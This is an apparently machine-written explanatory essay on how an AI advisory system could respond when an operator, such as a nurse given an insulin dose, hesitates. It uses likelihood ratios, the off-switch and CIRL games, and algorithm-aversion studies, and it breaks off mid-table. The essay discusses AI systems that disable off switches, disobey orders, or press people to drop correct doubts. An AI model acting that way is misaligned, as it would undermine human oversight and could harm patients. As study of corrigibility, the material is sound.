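# Operator reluctance in AI advisory systems: evidence or friction

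## What operator reluctance is and how an adviser can respond to it

Operator reluctance is the hesitation of a person deciding whether to act on a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, an AI system might process the chart of a hospital patient with diabetes whose blood sugar is high at supper time, and recommend 12 units of fast-acting insulin. The nurse who has to give the injection says, "I'm not sure about this one," but doesn't give a reason. Similar situations arise in medicine, aviation and AI development, and people in those fields disagree about what the system should do next.

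The nurse and her patient are invented, but the scenario is close to practice. In randomised trials with hospital patients who had type 2 diabetes, AI tools for adjusting insulin did no worse than expert endocrinologists, according to *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care* (2026). A later review of such trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), rates the evidence as preliminary and treats human oversight as still essential. Most nurses who use AI use it for less risky work. Twenter (2026), in *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles*, reports that 32% of nurses use AI daily, mainly for patient education, communication and paperwork. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance about who is responsible for errors.

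### Operators and advisers

The nurse is the operator, the person who receives the AI's advice and must decide or act on it. Engineers have long used the word in much this way, for the person at the controls of a machine. AI companies use it differently. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, applies "operator" to the companies and individuals who access Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build a product. It calls the people who then converse with the model "users". If the ward's system ran on Claude, the firm that built it would be the operator in Anthropic's sense and the nurse would be a user. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online text) defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors.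 Under that definition the hospital would be an operator because it deploys the system, but the nurse would not be one.

The adviser is an AI system that recommends or argues for a course of action but leaves the decision to a person. Advising is one of many jobs that people give to language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with such models and identified 17 recurring ways of dividing the work. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* (2026) proposes an advisory system for medicines in which pharmacists, physicians and other staff keep full authority to accept, modify or reject its recommendations.

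On hospital wards, the line between advice and instruction can blur. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Hilke Schellmann describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was taking in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys weren't working well enough, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

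The story rests largely on Hart's own account (the hospital would not discuss the case), and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The AI system had only raised a flag, but a protocol and a supervisor turned it into an order. By the time the order reached Hart, his objection looked like defiance.

### The signs, from delay to refusal

Reluctance is any sign that the operator is not ready to follow the advice. Delay is the faintest sign and is easy to misread. Ian Krajbich of Ohio State University, who has studied what people infer from one another's response times, suggests that friends who hesitate before a vaccination can make a person less sure about it, even if the friends do get vaccinated. He also says that a slower choice is sometimes just a more thoughtful one (Medical Xpress, 2021). A nurse who looks at a recommended dose of "12 units" for ten seconds may be doubting it,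 or she may be calculating the dose herself.

Reluctance can also take the form of rereading and repeated checking. Newly graduated nurses interviewed for *Insufficiently supported in handling responsibility and demands* described double-checking themselves and trying to read prescriptions critically. One pointed out that a nurse who cannot tell that a dose is unreasonable has no prompt to check it. Others had no time to read at all. So a nurse who proceeds without checking may be confident, rushed, or too new to the job to be worried.

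Next, the operator voices the doubt, though often to someone other than the adviser. In a survey of nurses in Ethiopian public hospitals, *Medication Administration Error Reporting and Associated Factors among Nurses*, 205 of 224 said they talked to other nurses when they had doubts while giving a medicine. An adviser that receives only what the nurse types or says to it would miss those conversations. It may receive a hedged question ("Is twelve right for him?") or a plain statement of doubt, and the wording may be poor. A nurse manager interviewed for *The ideal-reality gap* (2026) observed that nurses who speak up sometimes express themselves unclearly, so that what they convey differs from what they mean. The stages after this are a request for a second opinion and, finally, refusal.

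An override is a decision to act against the advice, as when the nurse gives eight units, or none, instead of the recommended twelve. Reluctance and override overlap but are not the same, since she may hesitate for a minute and then give all twelve. Some researchers define override more broadly. Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, asked 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify AI recommendations, and combined the answers into a single score.

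An adviser can sort signs of reluctance by strength, but whether the operator gives a reason, and what kind, matters at least as much.

Operator reluctance can be unease, a stated objection or a correction. Unease is reluctance for which the operator can't yet give a reason, as in "I'm not sure about this one." Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Schellmann that she often has the feeling "I don't feel right about this patient", perhaps from nothing more than how someone's skin looks. A stated objection gives a reason based on facts already in the chart, such as "Twelve is a lot for a man of his weight," and the adviser can respond by rechecking its working. A correction supplies a fact the adviser did not have, such as "He threw up his lunch and nobody wrote it down," and the adviser can redo its calculation. Hart's point about the catheter was a correction if the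 sepsis system had no record of the woman's dialysis. Unease is harder to respond to because the adviser has nothing to check beyond the fact that the nurse feels it.

### Pressing, yielding, probing and pausing

An adviser faced with that bare remark has four responses open to it.

The adviser can press, which means answering reluctance with more argument, urgency or emotional appeal for the same recommendation: "Twelve units fits his last three readings, and his sugar will keep climbing while you wait." Even if all of this is true, the adviser is pressing because it argued against the nurse's doubt without first finding out anything about it.

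The adviser can yield, dropping or changing its recommendation only because the operator resists, as in "All right, give him eight instead." Eight may turn out to be the better dose, but the adviser still has no grounds for recommending it. If the nurse had mentioned the lost lunch, moving from twelve to eight would have been an ordinary revision. Habitual yielding is one form of what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

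An adviser can probe, which means asking what lies behind the reluctance and checking the recommendation against the answer. It might ask, "What's bothering you about it? Has he eaten today?" The check is necessary because an adviser that asks, hears about the lunch and repeats "twelve units" without recalculating is still pressing the operator, though more politely.

Alternatively, the adviser can keep its recommendation but ask the operator to pause for more time or a second opinion. For example, it might say, "My figure is still twelve, but hold the injection and ask the charge nurse to look at it with you." This pause is a form of friction, which means anything that slows a decision. Designers often treat friction as a drawback, but some procedures include it deliberately as a safeguard.

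The responses combine, of course. An adviser might pause and then probe, or probe, find nothing and go back to arguing its case.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested a version of pressing. In a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient, 38 intensive care physicians saw dose recommendations on a screen, supposedly from an AI tool. Some of the doses were unsafe. For one unsafe dose per physician, a researcher playing the bedside nurse had three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop it. The decision stood in 95% of cases, but two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. A person did the pressing instead of the AI tool, and two people are too few to support a rate, but the result shows how pressing can do harm by removing a correct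 doubt.

### How much a hesitation can tell the adviser

An adviser can judge whether an operator's doubt is likely to be correct by using the method doctors use for diagnostic tests. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains this method for eye clinics. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. A test that came up positive for everyone would have perfect sensitivity but would be useless, so the likelihood ratio combines both figures. It is the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disease, divided by the probability of a positive result in someone who does not.

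We can treat the nurse as a diagnostic test, in which the "disease" is a recommendation that is wrong for the patient and a "positive result" is a hesitation. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 5% of the adviser's recommendations are wrong, and that nurses hesitate over 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Hesitation then has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, because nurses accept 80% of the right recommendations without hesitating. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so nurses are three times as likely to hesitate over a wrong recommendation as over a right one.

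To use the ratio, turn the starting chance into odds, multiply, and turn the result back into a chance. A 5% chance of error is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 19. That is 3 chances in 22, or about 14%. Counting cases gives the same answer, and many people find it easier to follow. Here are 1,000 recommendations with the same invented rates:

| | Dose wrong for the patient | Dose right for the patient | Total |
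|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse hesitates | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Nurse does not hesitate | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 hesitations, 30 (about 14%) concern a wrong dose. Given the nurse's remark, the chance of error is nearly triple the original 5%, but the dose is still right about six times in seven. Her silence would also have been evidence, because when nurses do not hesitate, 20 doses in 780 are wrong, which lowers the chance of error to about 2.6%.

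If nurses hesitated over 20% of wrong doses and 20% of right ones, the ratio would be 1. There would be 10 hesitations over wrong doses and 190 over right ones, so the chance that a dose was wrong when a nurse hesitated would be 5%, the same as the adviser's starting estimate. Alert fatigue, the numbness that sets in after too many prompts, could produce this pattern, because a nurse who balks out of fatigue will presumably balk at good and bad prompts alike. Clej and colleagues found that alert fatigue was the factor most strongly tied to nurses' intention to override. However, they measured intentions at one point in time and had no record of which recommendations were sound, so the ratio can't be calculated from their survey.

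In the simulated ward, Festor and colleagues asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommended dose if it were about to be given automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones, a ratio of about 2.9. They wanted a second opinion on 57% of the unsafe recommendations and 36% of the safe ones, a ratio of about 1.6. On Parikh and colleagues' scale, a ratio between 2 and 5 is a small increase in likelihood, and one between 1 and 2 is minimal. The participants were doctors rather than nurses, and the researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme, so subtler errors on a working ward might well produce lower ratios. Other researchers have measured ratios for clinical unease with real patients.

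The gap between 2.9 and 1.6 suggests that an adviser should not treat all reluctance alike. A flat refusal may deserve more weight than a second look at the screen. Parikh and colleagues similarly note that reducing a graded test result to "positive" or "negative" discards information, and that each level of the result can have its own ratio.

The chance that a recommendation is unsafe to begin with matters as much as the ratio does. One third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and the published percentages imply that about 59% of the doses physicians stopped were unsafe. If the same physicians worked on a ward where only 5% of recommendations were unsafe, the figure would fall to about 13%. An adviser cannot do this calculation without its own error rate, even with good data on how its nurses respond to safe and unsafe recommendations.

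People who accept all this arithmetic can still disagree about what the adviser should do when the nurse says she isn't sure. One view is that reluctance is evidence about the decision, which the adviser should weigh with everything else it knows. Another is that reluctance is often an error, and a good adviser tries to argue it away. A third is that the nurse has the authority to refuse, so her "no" stands regardless of what it indicates about the dose.

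## The case for treating reluctance as evidence

The case for treating reluctance as evidence rests on operators' private information, the economists' term for facts that one party has and the other lacks. Unlike the adviser, the operator is usually in the room. A nurse, for example, has seen her patient's face, heard how he answers questions and walked past whatever is on his bedside table, while the adviser has only his chart.

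These facts can reach the adviser without being put into words. Suppose the patient threw up his lunch and nobody recorded it. The nurse noticed a basin by the bed but didn't think about insulin. A minute later, the dose of twelve units seems wrong to her, and she can't say why. Because the basin helped cause her hesitation, the hesitation is some evidence that he vomited. An adviser that can't see the bedside can still register that she hesitated, and that may be the only sign of the vomiting it ever gets.

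The nurse's reluctance can be useful evidence even if she is no better at dosing than the adviser, as long as she has information the adviser lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected losses if someone used it optimally. By that measure, a mediocre judge who has seen the patient can be more valuable to the adviser than a second expert who has read the same chart.

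*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured such differences in a task where people and an AI model judged videos of faces. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, and the people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. The model relied more on whether a face flickered, while the people relied more on whether someone in the video had dark skin. The people's reliance on skin color shows that different information isn't always useful. A nurse might likewise hesitate because of how a patient looks to her, for reasons that have nothing to do with his blood sugar.

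A designer can't list in advance everything a nurse might notice. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that an algorithm that chooses which facts to show a person may not need such a list. If the person combines evidence well, a policy that is optimal for someone with no private information also gives the best worst-case result across everything she might privately know. The proof assumes that she is free to use what she knows, and an adviser that presses her to follow its advice puts that freedom at risk.

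### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *The Off-Switch Game*, though they were working on a different problem. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. They asked when a machine would do better by leaving the switch alone.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot has a possible action in mind, and its only objective is to do well by the human. It doesn't know how good the action would be for her. She does know, but she can't simply write her preferences down and hand them over. The robot moves first and has three options:

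- It can act at once, bypassing the human. She gets the value of the action, U, which may be positive or negative.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or presses the off switch, for a value of 0.

Deferring is worth choosing if it beats the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the gain as

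E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the expected value given what the robot knows, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. The first term is the value the robot can expect from deferring. The second is the best it can do alone.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once, which equals the expected harm she prevents.

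Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a human like this, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is true even for a very confident robot. If the chance of harm were 1% instead of 20%, acting at once would be worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9. They compare the result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value for someone who uses it properly. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is above or below zero.

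A shutdown is evidence about an action only if its likelihood depends on whether the action is a good idea. A shutdown caused by lightning is equally likely either way, so in diagnostic testing terms it has a likelihood ratio of 1. A robot that gave such shutdowns a chance to occur would only lose some good actions along with the bad ones.

In the basic game, the human's private information is about what she wants. Nurses and advisers generally want the same thing for the patient, and the nurse's private information is more often a fact, such as the basin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked some "key datum" that she had.

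### When the human makes mistakes

Real operators stop good actions and let bad ones through. Suppose the human errs with probability e in either direction. She lets the good action go ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8 × (1 − e), and she lets the bad one through with probability e, which costs 4e. Deferring is worth

8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4, so deferring is worse when the human's error rate, e, is above one third. Deferring is worth 6.8 if she is wrong 10% of the time. If she is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth 3.2, and the robot would do better to act without her.

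So the mathematics sets two conditions. The machine must be unsure whether its action is good, and the human must be right often enough. How often is enough depends on how unsure the machine is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a terrible judge of driving, so a big red off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible. (Critics of the whole approach object that a machine confident enough in itself would stop deferring to competent adults too.)

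In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with exaggerated uncertainty deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from. An adviser therefore needs an accurate estimate of its own error rate, even if inflating that estimate would make it defer more.

The original treatment of human error in the off-switch game assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err more when less is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of error. It shows that the decision depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case.

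The worked example can treat the two kinds of error separately. If the human stops a good action with probability f and lets a bad one through with probability m, deferring is worth 8 − 8f − 4m. An increase in f reduces this value twice as much as an equal increase in m, because good actions are much more common. A nurse who catches every bad dose but also blocks 60% of the good ones reduces the value to 3.2, which is less than the adviser gets by acting alone.

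Some rearranging connects this to the likelihood ratio of a stop. Deferring beats acting when

likelihood ratio × odds that the action is bad × (size of the harm ÷ size of the benefit) > 1

In the example, the odds are 1 to 4 and the harm is twice the benefit, so the ratio has to be above 2 for a refusal to be worth following. The ratio for the intensive care physicians in Festor and colleagues' study was about 2.9, so their refusals would be worth following with these invented payoffs.

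On a ward where only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the odds of an error drop to 1 to 19 and the ratio would have to exceed 9.5, well above what the same physicians achieve. Their refusals would be worth following automatically only if a wrong dose did more than about six and a half times as much harm as a right dose did good. That is plausible for insulin, since an overdose can kill and a short delay usually doesn't. The weight an operator's reluctance deserves therefore depends on how bad the possible mistakes are.

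### People who can't tell which option is better

In Wängberg and colleagues' model, a human who errs behaves like someone trying to get the worst outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive and also object that the robot never learns anything about what the human likes. In their version, the human first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, which in their running example are different amounts of butter in a risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and then decides whether to go ahead with a new recipe, do nothing or defer to her.

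Benavoli and colleagues model human limits in two ways. In the first, random noise affects a person's choices, so she chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal value but reliably between very different ones. In the second, she can't rank options that are too close in value, and answers "either".

The main result holds under both changes. A robot defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain about what she wants, and even then it may not. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that used a single best estimate of her preferences, with no measure of uncertainty, never deferred. If communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers even to a perfectly rational human, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has.

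The "either" answer matches unease more closely than anything in the original game. A nurse who doubts twelve units may have no opinion about whether eight would be better. When the human can't rank the options, the value of deferring becomes a pair of possible outcomes, and an uncertain robot's choice can depend on whether its designer has it judge the pair by the worse outcome or the better one. No theorem settles which the designer should use, so a cautious designer and an optimistic one could build advisers that respond differently to the same "either" answer.

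### Orders as clues

An adviser can treat reluctance as evidence without obeying it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the human wants and then acts on its estimate. When the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of her does better by inferring what she wants than by obeying. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

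A robot that can disobey orders may lose its advantage over an obedient one if its model is missing something. In simulations where the human cared about ten features of each action and the robot tracked fewer, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage and made the robot more obedient. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a machine should accept human correction even when its own code contains errors, which a proof about a well-specified machine doesn't guarantee.

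Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to detect the gap. A robot with the right list of features should be able to find some set of preferences that explains nearly any single order. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and records how often its own estimate would have led to the same action. If the two differ more than occasionally, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying.

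An insulin adviser could run a similar check. If nurses repeatedly hesitate to give doses that look fine on the chart, the adviser may well be missing a variable they can see, such as whether the patient ate. The pattern would be informative even if no single hesitation was.

### When the machine knows something too

All of these games assume that the human can judge the action at least as well as the machine's information would allow. This assumption is the argument's weakest point. If an adviser has processed three days of glucose readings that the nurse hasn't had time to open, her doubt may come from not knowing what they show.

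Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files with the help of an AI assistant. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

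| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, which is the −5. Legacy code on the new system fails harmlessly.

If the assistant always defers, the person's best policy is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. This yields −1 and +5 in two of the four cases and 0 in the other two, an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code, the payoffs are +3, −1, +5 and 0, where the 0 comes from the person blocking the crash. The average rises to 7/4. Always deferring is therefore a mistake here, even though the person is perfectly rational and she and the assistant want the same thing.

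Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely decide alone. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less often. This happens in a variant with three versions of the operating system when the person sees the full version number instead of just its first digit, even though the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. They don't know how common such cases are outside constructed examples. They also assume that asking for human feedback doesn't lower the payoff and that the game lasts one round.

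If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer to her with no loss, because she then has both sets of facts. If she can tell the assistant everything she has observed, it never needs to defer. The results are less consistent when they can share only some of what they have observed. In some games, adding a single possible message changes an assistant that always defers into one that hardly ever does.

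This suggests that an adviser should show the evidence before interpreting the nurse's response. If she hesitates at a bare "12 units", she may just not have seen the readings. If she has looked at them and still hesitates, that explanation is ruled out, and her doubt is stronger evidence that she knows something the adviser doesn't. When her reluctance is unease, she also can't report everything she has observed. She has taken in the basin but can't pass it on, so her hesitation still gives information to an adviser that has recorded every word she said.

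### From an off switch to a hesitation

An adviser isn't much like the robot in the game, because it can't give the injection itself. Its closest equivalent to acting at once is pressing the nurse until she goes along, and its closest equivalent to deferring is leaving her doubt unchallenged. If pressing works on nurses who are right as well as on those who are wrong, it has much the same effect as disabling the switch.

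The nurse also isn't much like the human in the game, who has made a decision by pressing the off switch. Someone who says "I'm not sure about this one" is still undecided. In the worked example, the ratio has to exceed 2 before an adviser should drop its recommendation. The adviser should therefore follow the physicians' refusals but keep its recommendation when they ask for a second opinion, because those requests had a ratio of only about 1.6.

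In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) extend the off-switch game to many rounds and add a human reply that is closer to hesitation. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game.) In a 100-round game, a robot proposes an action worth −1 and the human tells it to shut down. Another available action might be worth something, so the robot's best policy for their shared score is to ignore the instruction and propose that action next. Letting the human say "wait" fixes this because she can reject the proposal without ending the game. A shutdown command then means that nothing else is worth trying. Most hesitation on a ward is presumably a "wait", because the nurse wants the dose reconsidered and doesn't want to turn the adviser off.

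The basic game also leaves out an adviser's most obvious option, asking the nurse why. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their model. They worry that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. An adviser can learn more without taking any control away from the nurse.

### What a question is worth

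The same arithmetic can estimate the value of asking the nurse why she hesitates. The example keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 and assumes that she hesitates over bad doses with probability 1 − e and over good ones with probability e. It also assumes that her answer settles whether the dose is right. Asking then saves every good dose that her hesitation would have blocked. The only remaining losses come from bad doses she never hesitated over, which reduce the expected payoff by 4e. The policy's expected payoff is therefore 8 − 4e, before any deduction for the burden of asking.

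| Nurse's error rate | Go ahead regardless | Drop the dose whenever she hesitates | Ask whenever she hesitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 40% | 4 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A hesitation can be too unreliable to justify yielding and still be a good reason to ask a question. At an error rate of 40%, the adviser in the basic game should go ahead despite the nurse's hesitation, but asking is worth much more than either going ahead or yielding. Even at 50%, when her hesitation is pure noise, a question triggered by it works as a random check and catches half of the bad doses.

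Questions take time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, and is so annoying that it's practically useless. The nurse's hesitation helps the adviser choose which recommendations to ask about. With an error rate of 25%, she hesitates over 35% of them. Asking about those recommendations instead of dropping them adds 2 points per recommendation, averaged over all recommendations. Each of those questions is therefore worthwhile if its burden is less than about 5.7 points, which is more than half the benefit of a correct dose. Asking about the other 65% as well would add only 1 more point on average, so each extra question would be worthwhile only if its burden were less than about 1.5 points.

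These figures overstate the benefit of asking, because they assume that the answer always settles the matter. A nurse who only feels uneasy may reply that she doesn't know why. If only half of the questions got a useful answer, and the adviser dropped the dose otherwise, the gain at a 25% error rate would fall from 2 points to 1. A specific question such as "Has he eaten today?" may work better than "Why?", since she can answer it without knowing what prompted her doubt.

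A question can also inform the person who hears it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a setting where both sides have private information and asking carries a penalty. For example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a collapsing bracket that the floor operator can't see. The grab is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is collapsing. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the grab's expected value to her is 49, and she would let it go ahead.

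The robot can ask her before it moves, which lowers the payoff by 100. It knows about the bracket but not how much she cares about safety. If she understands that it asks only when it has found a problem, asking is worthwhile when the chance that she would then stop it exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. If she takes the question for a formality, she relies on her own 30% estimate and approves. Asking would then change nothing, so the robot's best policy is not to ask, and the stack comes down. Tong suggests making such questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. If an adviser asks "Has he eaten today?" about every dose, the nurse will soon treat the question as a formality. If it asks only when the answer could change the dose, the nurse has a reason to go back and check the bedside table.

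## The case for arguing reluctance away

On the invented ward with 1,000 recommendations, nurses hesitated 220 times, and in 190 of those cases the dose was right. People who think an adviser should argue reluctance away start from those 190 patients, who will get a worse dose or a late one if the nurse acts on the doubt. A doctor with a sound treatment plan explains it to a worried patient rather than dropping it, and if the first explanation fails, she tries another. On this view, an adviser with good grounds for twelve units owes the nurse the same effort.

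### Formulas against experts

The oldest support for this view comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He compared experts' forecasts of outcomes such as grades and parole violations with those of formulas, which combine the facts about a person the same way every time. The formulas did better across the 20 studies he reviewed, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount in *Algorithm Aversion*. In 2000, William Grove and four co-authors pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, and found that formulas beat people by 10% on average. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, that no more than 5% of those 136 studies favoured the clinician.

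If the formula is usually better, departing from it should usually do harm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) cites research in which people who adjusted a formula's forecasts often made them worse.

The record in medical diagnosis is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely superior to clinicians' judgment. The method that cleared more patients of a disease generally also missed more cases of it. The studies tested the rules on their own, and a rule might perform differently when a clinician uses it as advice.

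Even a large average advantage doesn't tell an adviser what to do when a nurse hesitates. Grove's 10% covers all cases, and she hesitates over only some of them. Here are two invented wards with 1,000 recommendations each:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right, all cases | 900 | 900 |
| Nurse right if she worked alone, all cases | 800 | 800 |
| Cases in which she hesitates | 100 | 100 |
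| Adviser right in those 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Nurse right in those 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Total right if she decides those 100 | 820 | 920 |

The adviser is more accurate overall than the nurse by the same margin on both wards. But letting her decide the doubtful cases results in 80 fewer correct doses on Ward A and 20 more on Ward B, so only on Ward A should the adviser try to persuade her to follow its advice. Comparing overall accuracy can't reveal this difference, so researchers need field data on what happens when people override the adviser.

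Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In an example of his that psychologists still use, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Meehl worried that experts are too quick to believe they have found such an exception.

### Doubts that aren't about the dose

Supporters of this view can also point to causes of reluctance unrelated to the quality of the advice. The best studied is algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues' term for people's habit of choosing a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm.

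In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business school students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases that showed them the model's results, their own, or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

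People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it was plainly better. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's in the business school task, and 90–97% more in another task about airline passengers. Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model win. Even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. (In the fourth, the gap was small enough to be chance.)

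People seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in that person in only one experiment out of four. People with no experience of the airline task also expected far too much of the model, guessing that it would rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right when it got 6 right.

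A nurse may hesitate for reasons other than a dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and that earlier tests of the supposed mistrust of algorithms gave mixed results.

The aversion experiments also differ from the ward in two ways. Participants made a single choice for all ten forecasts before seeing any of them, so they were rejecting a method and not a particular recommendation. They resemble a nurse who never trusts the system, not one who has accepted forty doses and balks at the forty-first. Participants also had exactly the same facts as the model, so the experiments left out the private information that makes a nurse's doubt worth having.

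Other biases could affect the decision to give a single dose. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. Suppose giving a dose to 1,000 similar patients would prevent serious harm in 10 and cause it in 4. Giving it is the better choice, but a nurse may hold back because she would feel responsible for the 4 but attribute the 10 to the disease. Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. If the patient has had eight units every evening this week, a nurse may want a stronger reason to give twelve than she had for giving eight.

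Fear of blame may add to this. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. But fear of blame can also push people to comply. Following the sepsis alert would have been safer for Adam Hart personally.

These causes make hesitation weaker evidence. Suppose a general bias makes the nurses on the hypothetical ward hesitate over half of the doses they would otherwise have accepted. They now hesitate over 80% of wrong doses instead of 60%, and over 60% of right ones instead of 20%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.33. The chance that a dose is wrong when a nurse hesitates falls from about 14% to under 7%.

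This is a good argument against yielding to every hesitation, but a weaker one for pressing the nurses to drop their doubts, because the nurses on this ward still notice everything they noticed before. Their useful doubts are now mixed with many others, and an adviser that argues against all of them has no way to identify the useful ones.

### A small say in the forecast

If someone objects to the machine and not to its answer, more argument for the answer may not help. Dietvorst and colleagues tried giving people some control instead. They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and told them that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. Of those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles,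 76% chose it. The people with this option also forecast more accurately, mostly because more of them used the model.

A later experiment with 816 people varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
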